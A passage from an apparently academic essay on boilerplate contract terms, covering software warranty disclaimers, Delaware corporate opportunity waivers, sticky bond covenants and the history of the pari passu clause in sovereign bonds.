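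The model also makes it puzzling that so many sellers disclaim. If the seller in the example expected four later periods instead of one, it would offer the warranty even if it thought the low cost was only 17% likely. Yet only 11% of sellers kept the implied warranties in 2003. The others may have been sure that the cost was high, or afraid of one enormous claim. They may also have been unable to charge the extra 10. A buyer who doesn't know whether a licence includes a warranty won't pay more for one that does, and without the higher price the seller loses money even if the warranty costs only 4.

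### Teaching buyers their rights

Some scholars and judges defend the merchantability rule by arguing that it teaches buyers the law. A standard disclaimer can do this as well as an original one. Verkerke's *Legal ignorance and information-forcing rules* describes a family of rules with this aim, all of which let the more sophisticated party opt out only through clear wording. Similarly, courts have read some employment contracts as protecting workers against dismissal unless the employer clearly says otherwise.

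But the buyer has to read the sentence. Verkerke argues that people mostly don't, and that these rules instead produce "a profusion of boilerplate language in largely unread contract documents". The best evidence comes from web browsing records. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009) followed 45,091 households on the websites of 66 software companies to test the "informed minority" argument, which holds that a few careful shoppers can keep every seller's terms fair because competing sellers don't want to lose them. The version published in 2014 reported that only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence, and that most of those read only a small part.

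Marotta-Wurgler tested whether more shoppers would read licences that were easier to find. Using data on 47,399 households and 81 software retailers, she compared licences that shoppers had to accept by clicking "I agree" with licences behind a link at the bottom of the page. The click raised readership by only about 0.36 percentage points, and overall readership was between 0.1% and 1%. She counted anyone who spent one second on the licence page as a reader, though the average licence had about 2,300 words. She estimated that readership would have to rise ten- to a hundredfold before an informed minority could plausibly exist.

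Her records covered visits to retailers' websites, so they would have missed a buyer who read the licence after paying, while installing the program. Some buyers may also have had little reason to read the disclaimer because they knew from experience, rather than because of the altering rule, that software comes without guarantees.

The conspicuous print may still have benefits that don't depend on the ordinary buyer learning anything. Verkerke considers several, including that reviewers and consumer advocates can read the terms for everyone and that a clear clause makes later disputes cheaper to settle. He also suggests that a company that disclaims legal liability may be signalling that it would rather handle complaints through informal norms than through the courts. In software, that could mean fixing the bug or refunding an unhappy customer. He finds it unclear whether these benefits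 justify the rules.

Lawmakers could make the opt-out harder to ignore. Verkerke mentions requiring sellers to recite the terms, quizzing buyers on them or bringing in a lawyer. Buyers would learn more from any of these than from capital letters, but for a $15 program the measures would cost more than the knowledge is worth.

### Is the disclaimer simply the right term?

Sellers may all use the same disclaimer because it suits a mass-market product. A software company sells identical copies to people who use them on different machines for different purposes, and it can't tell who will lose a day's work and who will lose a year's accounts. One bug can affect every copy at once, so the claims would all arrive together. If the company offered a warranty, it would have to charge every buyer for the risk, and careful buyers who keep backups would pay for careless ones. Most buyers might prefer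 a cheaper program without a warranty.

In her 2008 article, Marotta-Wurgler sets out a related argument that even a monopolist will offer a warranty if buyers would pay extra for it, because it can profit from the extra charge. Her finding that terms hardly vary with market power fits this argument. In a separate study of 515 software sellers, she found that those who showed the licence only after payment had terms no more one-sided than those who showed it beforehand. Sellers who wanted to exploit hidden terms would be expected to make them more one-sided.

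Buyers' failure to read licences could also explain these findings. If almost nobody reads them, a seller gains no customers by offering better terms, however many competitors it has and whether it shows the licence before or after payment. Terms would then be uniform even if buyers would pay for a warranty they understood. The argument about monopolists holds only if buyers know what terms they are getting, and the browsing data suggest that they usually don't.

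The range of products also weakens the efficiency argument, which is convincing for a $15 program but much less so for a $12,000 one. The buyer of the expensive program is probably a business, and the seller could afford to ask what the buyer needs. Three sellers in ten do give a limited promise that the program will work. Checking whether they sell the more expensive or more reliable products would test the efficiency argument better than counting disclaimers. Sellers may also have more choice than the uniformity implies. Gibson (2018) used the contracts from a real consumer purchase to argue that a transaction with no boilerplate is a realistic option.

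Some lawmakers have barred the opt-out. In Vermont, language that tries to exclude the implied warranties on consumer goods is unenforceable, according to the statute in FindLaw's *Exclusion or modification of warranties*. That protects buyers, but it also means no one can learn anything from what the seller writes.

The American Law Institute, a private body that drafts model legal rules, chose a narrower rule in the software contract principles it approved in 2009. As Marotta-Wurgler describes it, the seller would give an implied warranty that the software has no material hidden defects that the seller knows about, and could not disclaim it. A seller could still sell a program with a known fault without being liable if it described that particular fault to the buyer, because the fault would no longer be hidden. A paragraph copied from another company's licence would not do that.

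## Corporate opportunity waivers in Delaware

In Delaware, the legal home of about half of America's public companies, directors, officers and controlling shareholders owe their company a duty of loyalty. One part of that duty, the corporate opportunity doctrine, bars them from taking a deal that belongs to the company unless they have offered it to the company and the company has turned it down. As the statute is worded, companies can opt out of this default only by being specific.

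It is often hard to tell which deals belong to the company. Delaware courts ask whether the company could afford the deal, whether the deal is in its line of business, whether the company had an interest or expectancy in it, and whether taking it would put the director in conflict with the company. Rauterberg and Talley (2017), in *Contracting Out of the Fiduciary Duty of Loyalty*, call this a doctrine of "startling complexity and unpredictability".

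The doctrine suits most shareholders, who don't want managers to keep the best deals for themselves. It causes trouble for venture capital firms that own stakes in many young companies and put their own people on the boards. A deal that reaches one of these directors may belong to several companies. The traditional solution is to tell all of them, which leaves them bidding against each other. When the online lender Prosper filed its charter with regulators in 2007, its four outside directors, three of whom worked in venture capital, also sat on the boards of at least fourteen other companies.

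For an investor like this, the doctrine works as a penalty default. The investor also has information that other shareholders would like, such as which kinds of deals it plans to pursue elsewhere. A waiver that listed those kinds of deals would give them that information.

### The word "specified"

In 1989 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss a challenge to a Tri-Star Pictures charter amendment that protected directors who took opportunities belonging to the company. Delaware law did not let a charter excuse directors from liability for disloyalty, and the ruling left companies without a safe way to settle in advance whether directors could take such opportunities. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Disloyal Managers and Shareholders' Wealth* (2023), state legislators noted that the corporate opportunity doctrine was a particular problem for small companies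 seeking venture funding.

Delaware's legislature responded in 2000 with section 122(17) of its General Corporation Law. A company may use its charter or a board decision to renounce its interest in "specified business opportunities or specified classes or categories of business opportunities". On its face, the section doesn't let a company renounce its interest in all business opportunities.

The official synopsis published with the bill is looser, allowing a company to define a category in any manner, including by line of business, period of time, location or the identity of the person who receives the opportunity. If the recipient's identity is enough, a waiver covering every deal that reaches one named investor might count as specific. According to the synopsis, courts still apply the duty of loyalty to the decision to adopt a waiver. A court could therefore invalidate a waiver that a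 controlling shareholder pushed through a board he dominated.

### What companies wrote

Companies can put these waivers in charters, contracts or board resolutions, so Rauterberg and Talley searched a copy of the Securities and Exchange Commission's database, which held more than 21 million company filings from 1995 to March 2016. They looked for sentences that combined a phrase such as "corporate opportunity" with a word such as "waive" or "renounce", and found 10,682 candidate passages.

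They and their research assistants read a random 1,000 of these and found 628 genuine disclosures from 427 companies. They then trained a classifier on the results, and it agreed with the human coding 93.5% of the time. In the full set, it found 6,859 disclosures from 1,592 companies. Commentators had believed that few companies used the statute.

Of the 628 disclosures, 237 contained the waiver itself and the rest described a waiver elsewhere. Some passages fall into more than one row of the table.

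| What the company gave up | Share of all 628 disclosures | Share of the 237 waivers themselves |
|---|---|---|
| All opportunities | 36.0% | 46.8% |
| All but certain opportunities | 47.6% | 42.6% |
| Specified opportunities only | 16.6% | 15.6% |
| Nothing (the company expressly kept its rights) | 1.1% | 0.4% |

Only about one disclosure in six follows the pattern the statute seems to require. A company that disclosed its waiver several times could count more than once.

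In 2007, the software company NetSuite adopted one of the broadest waivers. Its board resolved that the company "waives Mr. Ellison's obligation" to present corporate opportunities to it. Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle, was a major shareholder in NetSuite. The resolution identifies who benefits, which is useful to investors, but doesn't describe the types of deals it covers.

When the French group Vivendi took control of the games company Activision, Activision's charter set a rule for people who worked for both companies. A deal that suited both "shall belong to Vivendi" unless someone had "expressly offered" it to the person in his or her role at Activision. The exception depends on how the person receives the deal, so it would suit a mining company just as well as a games company.

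Rauterberg and Talley give no example of a narrow waiver. A hypothetical one might let a named investor pursue oil leases in Texas until 2030. Other shareholders would learn from it where the investor expected to compete with the company.

Waivers vary more in whom they protect. About 72% of the disclosures cover directors, 49% cover officers and 36% cover shareholders. Prosper's waiver covered every director who was not also an employee. It is odd that so many cover officers, who usually work for the company full-time and have less reason to pursue deals elsewhere.

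Readers also learn more from the presence of a waiver than from the presence of a software seller's warranty disclaimer, because many companies don't have a waiver. Oil and gas companies make up 9.7% of the disclosures that Rauterberg and Talley could match to financial data, but only 4.0% of the companies in their comparison database. Rauterberg and Talley suggest that investors in that industry often own stakes in several companies, though they haven't tested this.

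### What the courts have decided

In *Wayne County Employees' Retirement System v. Corti*, decided by the Delaware Court of Chancery in 2009, a shareholder challenged the Activision waiver, arguing that the charter waived nearly every claim instead of specifying which opportunities the company was giving up. Chancellor William Chandler declined to rule on the point because no one had yet taken a disputed deal and he considered the possible harm "too remote and speculative". Delaware's Supreme Court affirmed his decision in 2010.

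When Rauterberg and Talley published in 2017, they knew of no other Delaware opinion that had engaged with section 122(17). They thought the synopsis would make it hard for a challenger to win. In a 2012 case about children's clothing and other retail businesses, a judge rejected a waiver defence without reaching the question, because the controlling shareholder had never signed the supposed waiver. Delaware amended its corporation law in 2024, but the changes "did not overhaul" section 122(17), according to a law firm's client note, *Delaware Modernizes Corporate Opportunity and Conflict-of-Interest Law* (Glassman, 2025).

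This uncertainty may itself encourage broad drafting. The Activision charter renounces claims "to the fullest extent permitted by law", which gives a court a reason to trim the clause if it goes too far. Chandler's decision did not settle whether courts will trim an overbroad waiver or strike it down entirely. A drafter loses nothing by asking for too much if courts trim, but a narrow waiver is safer if they strike down the whole clause.

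### Evasion or informed choice

Broad wording can make economic sense rather than being evasive, and Rauterberg and Talley use a model to show when. Every new project brings in $100, and projects differ in how much of the work is verbal and how much is technical. An even mix costs the company the least, $20, and each percentage point away from that mix adds $4, so the company can profit from projects that are between 30% and 70% verbal. A director may be able to do some of these projects herself, and she and the company together gain most when each project goes to whoever can do it more cheaply.

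Suppose the director is a specialist who can do a 40% verbal project for $20 but whose costs rise by $15 for each point away from 40%. She is cheaper than the company only between about 36% and 42%, so the best waiver lists that narrow class of projects. Suppose instead that she represents a large investor whose costs are $70 for the same project and rise by only 60 cents for each point away from 40%. The company is then cheaper only between about 37% and 66%, so the best waiver covers everything except the company's core business.

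A waiver of everything makes sense in this model only if the director can always pursue opportunities at lower cost than the company. Rauterberg and Talley call this case "slightly bizarre", because the company would have little reason to be in business. Yet 36% of the disclosures take this form. Rauterberg and Talley suggest that some of these companies may already be working at full capacity, and that young companies short of cash may be paying investors with future deals. Companies may also want to avoid lawsuits under an unpredictable doctrine. Almost any company would want that, so we can infer little about a company from a waiver adopted for this reason.

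Under the model, the exception in an "all but" waiver should be the company's core business, so it should differ between a games company and a mining company. This makes the exception a better test of these waivers than their breadth. Activision's exception doesn't depend on its business. The published categories combine exceptions that depend on the business with those that don't, so the 48% figure can't show how many companies described what they were keeping.

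Share price data partly support the view that investors notice these waivers and accept them. For the 81 companies with enough trading data, Rauterberg and Talley compared share price movements when a waiver was first disclosed with what the wider market would predict. Over the four days starting the day before disclosure, prices rose on average 1.5% to 1.75% more than predicted, depending on the method, and each estimate was statistically significant. Over three or five days, the gains were smaller and mostly not significant.

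The breadth of the waiver made little difference. Prices rose by 1.66% for the 55 companies with broad waivers and by 1.32% for the 26 with narrow ones. Smaller companies gained 2.30% and larger ones 0.66%, which fits the legislators' concern about small companies that need outside funding.

These results are weak evidence that investors price a waiver's wording. Companies usually disclose a waiver alongside other news, such as a large investment or a spin-off, and the stock price reflects all of it. Rauterberg and Talley reply that the waiver may be what makes the deal possible, so the deal's benefits belong in the measurement. That would justify having a waiver but wouldn't explain why a company chose a broad one.

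The comparison by breadth counted a waiver as broad if it covered "all" opportunities or went as far as the law allowed, so an "all but" waiver without such wording would count as narrow even if it gave up almost everything. Prices may also have risen similarly for broad and narrow waivers because investors never looked at the scope. Many companies adopt a waiver when they first sell shares to the public, but the study had to leave out companies without enough earlier trading. It therefore can't detect whether investors in those companies take the waiver into account in the initial share price.

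### Partnerships and limited liability companies

Delaware sets no comparable specificity requirement for limited partnerships. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Upholds Waiver of All Fiduciary Duties and Bars All Claims* (2016) explains that a partnership agreement can remove every fiduciary duty (the duties of loyalty and care that managers owe to investors). Only the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing must remain, and investors rarely win claims based on it. Miller and Antonucci's *Default Rules and Fiduciary Duty Waivers in Alternative Entities* (2021) describes the same freedom for Delaware's alternative entities generally, including limited liability companies (LLCs).

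Drafters use this freedom. Brent Horton's 2013 study of publicly traded entities found that 58% of limited partnerships and 29% of LLCs eliminated all fiduciary duties. Manesh's 2012 article, *Contractual freedom under Delaware alternative entity law*, examined the agreements of publicly traded partnerships and LLCs, and Rauterberg and Talley cite it as evidence of "widespread waiver and exculpation of fiduciary duties".

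Manesh later argued in *What is the Practical Importance of Default Rules* that the default rules for these entities "prove largely irrelevant", because the promoters write the agreement and public investors can only accept or reject it. AcaWiki's *The Siren Song of Unlimited Contractual Freedom* summarises a similar complaint by two Delaware judges, Leo Strine and Travis Laster, that the agreements are long, convoluted and one-sided in favour of management. Rauterberg and Talley quote a study of LLCs by Peter Molk, who found "very little evidence" of the efficient bargaining that supporters of contractual freedom expect.

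These figures can't show what effect the word "specified" has in corporations. A corporate opportunity waiver removes one part of the duty of loyalty, while many partnership agreements remove that whole duty and the duty of care. Corporations and partnerships also differ in their businesses and investors.

Maryland would make a better comparison. Its statute lets corporations waive "classes or categories" of opportunities but omits Delaware's word "specified". If Maryland companies wrote waivers as narrow as Delaware's, that word would probably have little effect. Rauterberg and Talley's hand-coded sample has only about 19 disclosures from Maryland companies, too few to settle the matter. Other legislatures have kept "specified", including Pennsylvania's, whose *Renunciation of business opportunities* (Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes, 2022) repeats Delaware's formula almost exactly.

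## Standard covenants in corporate bonds

A Delaware company whose charter doesn't address corporate opportunities is also using a standard term, because the same default rule applies to every other company that leaves the subject out. Kahan and Klausner (1996) use a similar example in *Path Dependence in Corporate Contracting* to show why a company might not want a rule written for its own circumstances. A tailored rule costs more to draft and may contain mistakes. No court has interpreted it, and investors have to work out what it is worth. The same reasoning applies to corporate bonds, whose contracts contain many clauses in nearly the same words.

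A corporate bond is a loan that a company divides into tradable pieces and sells to many investors, usually through a bank called an underwriter. The investors rely mainly on covenants, the promises in the bond contract that restrict what the company may do while it owes them money. Covenants can limit dividends and other payments to shareholders, new borrowing, mergers, and asset sales.

Without covenants, investors would rely on default rules that protect them only weakly. Badawi (2019), in *Debt Contract Terms and Creditor Control*, studied what happened after two Delaware decisions limited directors' default duties to creditors. Restrictive terms became more common in Delaware companies' bonds, while their loan agreements did not become detectably stricter. Bond drafters can therefore respond when a default rule changes.

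In both corporate and government bond markets, the borrower's lawyers do most of the drafting, according to *Contractual Landmines* (Scott, Choi and Gulati 2024). The underwriter nominally represents the investors, but its main interest is in selling the bonds. A weak default therefore hurts investors, who take no part in writing the terms that replace it.

*Sticky Covenants* (De Franco, Vasvari and colleagues, 2013) describes a typical covenant as a prohibition followed by exceptions. The prohibition might bar the company from borrowing more money. The first exception depends on a financial test, and might allow borrowing if the company's earnings would still cover its interest and similar fixed costs twice over. Further exceptions, such as one for bank loans, need no test. A bond's covenants often take up more than 20 pages.

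Two bonds can use the same wording and still differ a great deal, because one might require earnings of twice the fixed costs and the other five times. The numbers and exceptions can be tailored to a particular company even when the wording around them is boilerplate, so a reader can learn about the company from them.

### Why drafters copy old clauses

Lawyers usually start from an earlier contract when drafting a clause, and scholars have offered several explanations for why they leave most of it unchanged.

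Drafters reuse standard clauses partly because other people have already tried them. Charles Goetz and Robert Scott wrote in 1985 about formulation errors, in which the parties write a clause they think is clear and later discover it isn't. Kahan and Klausner use the term learning benefits for what a drafter gains from a clause's past use, including fewer errors, quicker drafting, court rulings on what the clause means, and investors who know how to price it. If learning benefits explain stickiness, drafters should be most reluctant to change clauses that courts have interpreted, but should drop a clause once a court reads it in a way nobody wanted.

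Network benefits come from other people's future use. A video recorder was worth more when many households owned one, because more tapes were available. A company gains if others go on using its clause, because courts will keep interpreting it and lawyers and analysts will stay familiar with it. Suppose a better clause would save each of 100 companies $300,000, but a company switching alone would pay an extra $500,000 because investors didn't know the wording. The first company to switch would lose $200,000, so none would go first. If they all switched and investors learned the new wording, each would gain $300,000. With network benefits, we should expect long periods without change, followed by sudden moves when some event persuades drafters that everyone else is about to switch.

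A company's managers also learn which deals its existing covenants allow, and a new bond with different covenants would make them check every deal against both sets. The effort of switching should lead a company to copy its own last bond even after other companies have changed their covenants.

In *On the Stickiness of Default Rules* (2006), Omri Ben-Shahar and John Pottow added another explanation. A party who proposes an unfamiliar term, even a harmless one that costs nothing to draft, may arouse suspicion because the other side wonders why they want it. Fear of that suspicion can stop parties from opting out. If so, drafters should rarely depart from a standard term alone, and should change one mainly when they can point to an outside reason, such as a new law.

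The lawyer may also prefer the standard clause when a tailored one would serve the client better. Kahan and Klausner point out that a clause that works attracts little notice, while one that fails can cost the lawyer clients or lead to a malpractice suit. They borrow a model of investment decisions by the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, in which people follow the crowd because it lets them share the blame. If lawyers' incentives explain stickiness, a law firm should use similar wording for different clients, and the wording should change more readily where clients supervise their lawyers closely.

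People may also just prefer whatever they already have. In one experiment that Kahan and Klausner describe, 38 people received a lottery ticket, 39 received three dollars, and each could then swap. Because chance decided who got which, about half should have wanted to swap, whatever their tastes, but only 22 of the 77 did. A drafter who sees the standard form as the status quo might keep it even if a new clause cost nothing to write. Kahan and Klausner also discuss anchoring, the tendency to adjust too little from a starting point, which predicts that drafters who revise a clause will stay closer to its wording than if they had started with a blank page. Kahan and Klausner were cautious about applying these experiments to bonds, where far more money is at stake.

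### What the bond studies found

In *Standardization and Innovation in Corporate Contracting (or the Economics of Boilerplate)*, Kahan and Klausner (1997) tested several of these explanations on event risk covenants, which became common in the late 1980s. Debt-financed takeovers were leaving existing bondholders with claims on much riskier companies, and the new covenants offered them some protection. The study found "moderate to strong support" for the presence of learning or network benefits and of switching costs. In a sample they describe as small, De Franco and colleagues report that the change-of-control covenant matched the one in the company's previous bond in 98% of cases, across the 27 provisions it usually contains.

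The 1997 study also found that underwriters significantly influenced which terms companies chose. According to the 1996 article, investment banks coordinated standard terms to a limited extent and law firms did not.

The terms that became standard weren't necessarily good. *The Strategy of Boilerplate* lists two features of event risk covenants that Kahan and Klausner considered poor, a right to sell the bond back to the company at face value and a trigger that depends on a fall in the bond's credit rating. The right to sell at face value works badly when interest rates have moved. If a bond with a face value of 100 was trading at 110 before a takeover because rates had fallen, its holder loses 10 by selling it back, while a holder whose bond was trading at 90 because rates had risen gains 10.

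De Franco and colleagues studied 1,825 bonds that American companies issued between 2000 and 2009. Analysts at Moody's, the credit rating agency, had scored eight covenants in each bond from 0 (no protection) to 3 (strong protection), for a maximum total of 24. The average total was 11.8. In 83.4% of cases, the total matched that of the company's previous bond.

De Franco and colleagues then estimated how much a new bond's total rose for each extra point on earlier bonds. The figures come from separate calculations.

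| Earlier bonds used for comparison | Rise in the new bond's total per extra point |
|---|---|
| The same company's previous bond | 0.83 |
| Bonds of companies in the same industry and credit category | 0.78 |
| Bonds sold by the same underwriter | 0.63 |
| Bonds on which the company's lawyers had worked | 0.85 |
| Bonds on which the underwriter's lawyers had worked | 0.74 |

When all the predictors were combined, the company's own previous bond was the strongest. The link weakened slowly, from 0.94 for a previous bond less than a year old to 0.64 for one issued eight to ten years earlier. Part of the link came from companies returning to the same underwriter and lawyers. An underwriter's earlier bonds for the same company predicted the new total much better (0.51) than its bonds for other companies (0.16), so underwriters seem to have carried each client's terms forward more than they spread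 a house style.

Covenants responded only modestly to a company's circumstances. They were about 3% stricter when Moody's and S&P disagreed about a bond's rating, which suggests outsiders found the company hard to judge, and about 7% stricter when credit was tight.

These results may overstate stickiness. De Franco and colleagues acknowledge that a company's risks may also persist, which would make similar covenants appropriate. Moody's began its scoring service in 2006 and scored many of the earlier bonds in hindsight, so an analyst may have given a company's second bond the same score out of habit. The scores also measure strength rather than wording, and lawyers can provide the same protection in different words.

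A later study by the same team, *Similarity in the Restrictiveness of Bond Covenants* (De Franco, Vasvari and colleagues, 2020), casts doubt on the importance of underwriters. It compared 996 bonds with others issued during the previous year in the same industry and credit category. Bonds that shared a law firm were about a third of a standard deviation more alike, but sharing an underwriter made no detectable difference. Underwriters may have mattered more in the 1980s because event risk covenants were new and investors had not yet settled on what they wanted.

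Closer supervision also seems to make lawyers revise terms more often, as the explanation based on their incentives predicts. In *Revising Boilerplate*, Choi, Scott and Gulati (2019) studied the "No Recourse" clause, which typically protects people such as a company's directors and shareholders from claims for its debts. They found more revision in private companies' deals, where they expected lawyers' interests to be closer to their clients', than in public companies' deals. In *Bond Covenants, Bankruptcy Risk, and the Cost of Debt*, Mansi, Qi and Wald found that 4 of 24 common covenants were associated with a significantly higher risk of bankruptcy, partly because of faulty design. Companies whose in-house lawyers helped structure the bond were less likely to use those four.

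### Clauses that lose their meaning

In a 2017 article on what they called the "black hole problem", Choi, Gulati and Scott argued that repeated copying also erodes a clause's meaning, and that small additions by successive drafters make the damage worse. (Dari-Mattiacci and Marotta-Wurgler use "black hole" differently, for a clause that outlives its purpose.) Once drafters have forgotten what the original clause was for, they can't tell whether an extra phrase changes its meaning. The best-known example is the pari passu clause in government bonds, which led Gulati and Scott to interview sovereign debt lawyers for their book *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction*.

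*Contractual Landmines* looks for other examples in government bonds. Some of the wording came from corporate contracts, where it made sense. In a standard negative pledge clause, the borrower promises not to give another lender a claim over its assets without securing the bonds "equally and ratably". A bankrupt company's assets can be sold and the proceeds shared out, but a country cannot be liquidated. The clause seldom matters for governments because they rarely pledge assets. However, a foreign central bank may have to take collateral before making an emergency loan. An activist creditor, meaning an investor who resists a debt settlement in the hope of a better payout, could then use the clause to threaten a lawsuit.

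A cross-default clause lets bondholders demand immediate repayment if the borrower fails to pay its other debts. Most government bonds limit the clause to similar debts, such as foreign-currency bonds traded on an exchange. Some extend it to any "unsecured or public debt", so a dispute over one firefighter's salary could in theory trigger it.

A typical "manifest error" clause lets a trustee acting for the bondholders correct obvious mistakes without asking them. A Zambian bond issued in 2012 gave that power to the government and its paying agent. It also allowed any other change that "in the sole opinion of the Issuer" did no material harm to the bondholders.

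Scott and colleagues identified 17 such landmines and found an average of nine per contract in 100 government bond contracts from 2020 to 2022. They counted wording as a landmine if at least one party had used it as leverage in a later negotiation. Eight of the 17 appear to be deliberate changes that help governments, six are drafting errors and three are leftovers from older contracts.

Their account of who benefits rests partly on the views of 31 experienced lawyers. They divide the market into "gurus", who work on both new bonds and debt restructurings, and "novices", who work only on new bonds. Gurus add vague wording that helps the governments they represent and correct errors that hurt those governments. Through haste and inexperience, novices introduce errors that tend to help activist creditors. Since activist creditors take no part in the drafting, wording that helps them is probably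 accidental. As gurus became more common after the early 1990s, errors became rarer, while deliberate changes and leftover wording persisted.

The lawyers disputed part of this account, denying that anyone inserts wording to gain an advantage. One said the most he had seen was a lawyer not fighting hard to correct language that favoured the client. Another defended much of the vague wording as compromises particular governments had needed, but worried that it sometimes spread to deals where nobody needed it. Tailored wording then becomes boilerplate, and a reader who takes it as evidence of a government's particular concerns will be misled.

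### Which explanations hold up

Switching costs have the most direct support, since a company's previous bond closely predicts its next one. Learning benefits are a good reason to keep a clause whose meaning courts have settled, but they don't explain why drafters keep one that nobody understands.

Network benefits would explain why drafters tend to change terms at around the same time. Choi and colleagues found that industry-wide events signalling that other lawyers were about to revise a clause were key to widespread change, and that large law firms seemed to speed it up. *Innovation in Boilerplate Contracts*, a study of government bonds issued between 1995 and early 2004, found that borrowers may adopt a standard term without preferring it, and that change came after an "interpretive shock". But lawyers who want to share the blame would also wait for others to change first, as would borrowers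 who fear looking suspicious, so these findings fit all three explanations.

The landmines are evidence against the fear that unfamiliar wording will make investors suspicious, at least for small edits. If investors quickly noticed such wording, governments could not have added so much of it. *Contractual Landmines* shares an author with a series of Financial Times articles about landmines in the bonds of countries in distress. In preliminary results, bond prices jumped after every article, which suggests that the market had not known about the wording. A company might still worry about a more visible change, such as dropping a covenant.

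The private-company deals support the explanation based on lawyers' incentives. So does the experience of one of the 31 lawyers, who pointed out an error to a young lawyer on the other side and found him "too petrified to change anything on his standard form". Attachment to the status quo remains possible, but the bond studies cannot separate it from switching costs, because either would lead a company to repeat its last bond.

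### The case for standard terms

Stickiness can be good for borrowers and investors. A standard clause is cheap to draft, and an investor comparing hundreds of bonds can assess it quickly. De Franco and colleagues found that bonds had lower yields when their covenants offered protection similar to that of comparable bonds. A one-standard-deviation increase in similarity was associated with a yield 0.11 percentage points lower, which they estimate would save the average borrower about $4 million over the life of the bond. Insurance companies, the largest investors in the bond market, bought more of the similar bonds, and there was modest evidence that these bonds traded more often.

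The researchers controlled for how strict the covenants were, so the lower yields don't simply reflect stronger protection. They think yields are lower because standard terms save investors time on analysis, and suggest this saving may be worth more than the better monitoring that tailored covenants would provide. On that view, standard terms make sense for most bonds, and investors can still learn about a particular company from its credit rating and accounts.

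Investors save this time by not examining every clause, so they may miss a change in one. Russia's government bonds traded at or above face value until the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. When the resulting sanctions made a default look certain, investors read the contracts closely and found more than half a dozen hidden clauses that could hurt them.

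## The pari passu clause in sovereign bonds

Lawyers who draft government bonds routinely include a pari passu clause, though many of them cannot explain it. Pari passu is Latin for "on equal footing", and the clause states that the bond will rank equally with the government's other debts. In modern bonds the clause doesn't displace a default rule, so it can't show how drafters respond to one, but it does show how long they will keep wording that many of them don't understand, and what they write once a court has made that wording expensive.

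### Equal ranking without a bankruptcy

A typical clause says that the notes "rank, and will rank, equally" in right of payment with the issuer's other external debt, as long as that debt is unsecured (backed by no collateral) and unsubordinated (not ranked behind other debt). In a company's bond, lawyers know this means that if the company fails and 60 is left for two equally ranked lenders owed 100 and 50, they receive 40 and 20.

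A country can't be liquidated, and no judge shares out its assets. Weidemaier, Scott and Gulati (2010) write in *Origin Myths, Contracts, and the Hunt for Pari Passu* that, in sovereign lending, "no one really knows what the pari passu clause means". Lawyers have argued for two readings. On the narrow reading, the government promises only not to give other debts a higher legal rank, for example by passing a law. On the broad or "ratable payment" reading, it also promises that whenever it pays one creditor, it will pay its equally ranked creditors in proportion.

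The difference matters most after a default. A government that can't pay usually offers its creditors new bonds worth less than the old ones. Some creditors, known as holdouts, refuse the exchange and sue for the full amount. They may win, but they struggle to collect because sovereign immunity protects most state property from seizure. On the narrow reading, the government can pay the new bonds and give the holdouts nothing. On the broad reading, every payment on the new bonds gives the holdouts a claim, which a court can enforce by blocking payments to the creditors who accepted the exchange.

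### Elliott Associates and Peru

Elliott Associates, an American hedge fund that buys the debts of troubled borrowers, used the broad reading against Peru. Peru guaranteed foreign loans to two Peruvian banks in 1983 and later defaulted. Most lenders agreed in 1996 to swap the debt for new bonds. Bratton (2004), in *Pari Passu and A Distressed Sovereign's Rational Choices*, describes how Elliott bought $20.7 million of the old debt for $11.4 million during the negotiations, refused the swap and sued in New York. It won a judgment for about $55.7 million.

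Defaulting governments rarely leave property where creditors can seize it. Elliott therefore went to Brussels, home of the clearing house Euroclear, which was about to pass on Peru's payment to holders of its new bonds. The 1983 contract ranked the debt "at least pari passu in priority of payment" with Peru's other external debt. On 26 September 2000, after hearing only Elliott's side, the Brussels Court of Appeal blocked the payment. Peru didn't want to default on its new bonds, so it paid Elliott.

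Other creditors tried the same tactic. In 2001 a federal court in California barred the Democratic Republic of Congo from paying its other external creditors unless it also paid the plaintiff proportionally. In 2003 an English court refused a similar request against the neighbouring Republic of Congo. A Brussels court granted an injunction in a case about Nicaragua's debt, but the appeal court reversed it in March 2004 because Euroclear was not a proper party. By 2004, drafters knew that the broad reading could succeed in court.

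Most people in the market thought the 2000 ruling was wrong. Bratton asked whether the broad reading might still benefit bondholders as a group. It makes default more painful, which discourages a government that could pay from claiming that it can't. It also makes it harder to impose losses on one class of bonds and strengthens bondholders' bargaining position. Lenders may want this when they lend but regret it in a crisis, when holdouts can spoil a deal that would help everyone else. Bratton argued that the parties "paper over" the conflict by drafting vaguely. If that's right, some of the vagueness was useful to both sides, and drafters had a reason to keep it.

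### The lawyers' stories

A drafter who disagreed with the Brussels court could have added a sentence saying so. Gulati and Scott examined more than 1,000 government bond contracts for *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction*. In over 90% of the contracts issued after the ruling, drafters did not try to clarify the clause.

Gulati and Scott's project also included interviews with more than 200 sovereign debt lawyers in New York, London, Frankfurt and Paris. When asked why the clause hadn't changed, the majority of the roughly two dozen most senior lawyers instead explained its origins, and some called contract terms "talismans" or "magic incantations". Weidemaier and colleagues tested five of these origin stories against more than 1,300 contracts and disclosure documents for bonds issued between 1823 and 2010.

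The most common explanation was that the clause stopped governments from earmarking revenue for newer lenders. Governments did earmark revenue, and about 44% of the 372 bonds issued before the end of the Second World War pledged an asset or income, including a Greek bond of 1914 backed by customs duties and a tobacco tax. But if lenders had used the pari passu clause to prevent informal earmarking, they should have paired it with a negative pledge clause, which restricts formal security for later lenders. Only one unsecured bond from the period contained both.

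The clause appears in 93% of the sample's unsecured government bonds from the 1960s and 71% of those from the 1970s. This counts against the second story, in which lawyers copied it by mistake from company bonds when governments returned to the bond market in the late 1980s. The law firms that handled the later deals had also worked on earlier ones, so they could have copied the clause from their own files. The dates also rule out the story that small banks demanded the clause because they resented their losses in the debt restructurings of the 1980s. That story would have supported Elliott's reading.

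Others traced the clause to the era of gunboat diplomacy, when foreign powers supposedly took over a defaulting country's customs revenue and paid creditors in order of rank. If so, lenders would have wanted the clause in loans to countries where the United States might intervene, such as Cuba and Panama. The researchers found nothing like it in those bonds, but they did find it in bonds issued by the United Kingdom.

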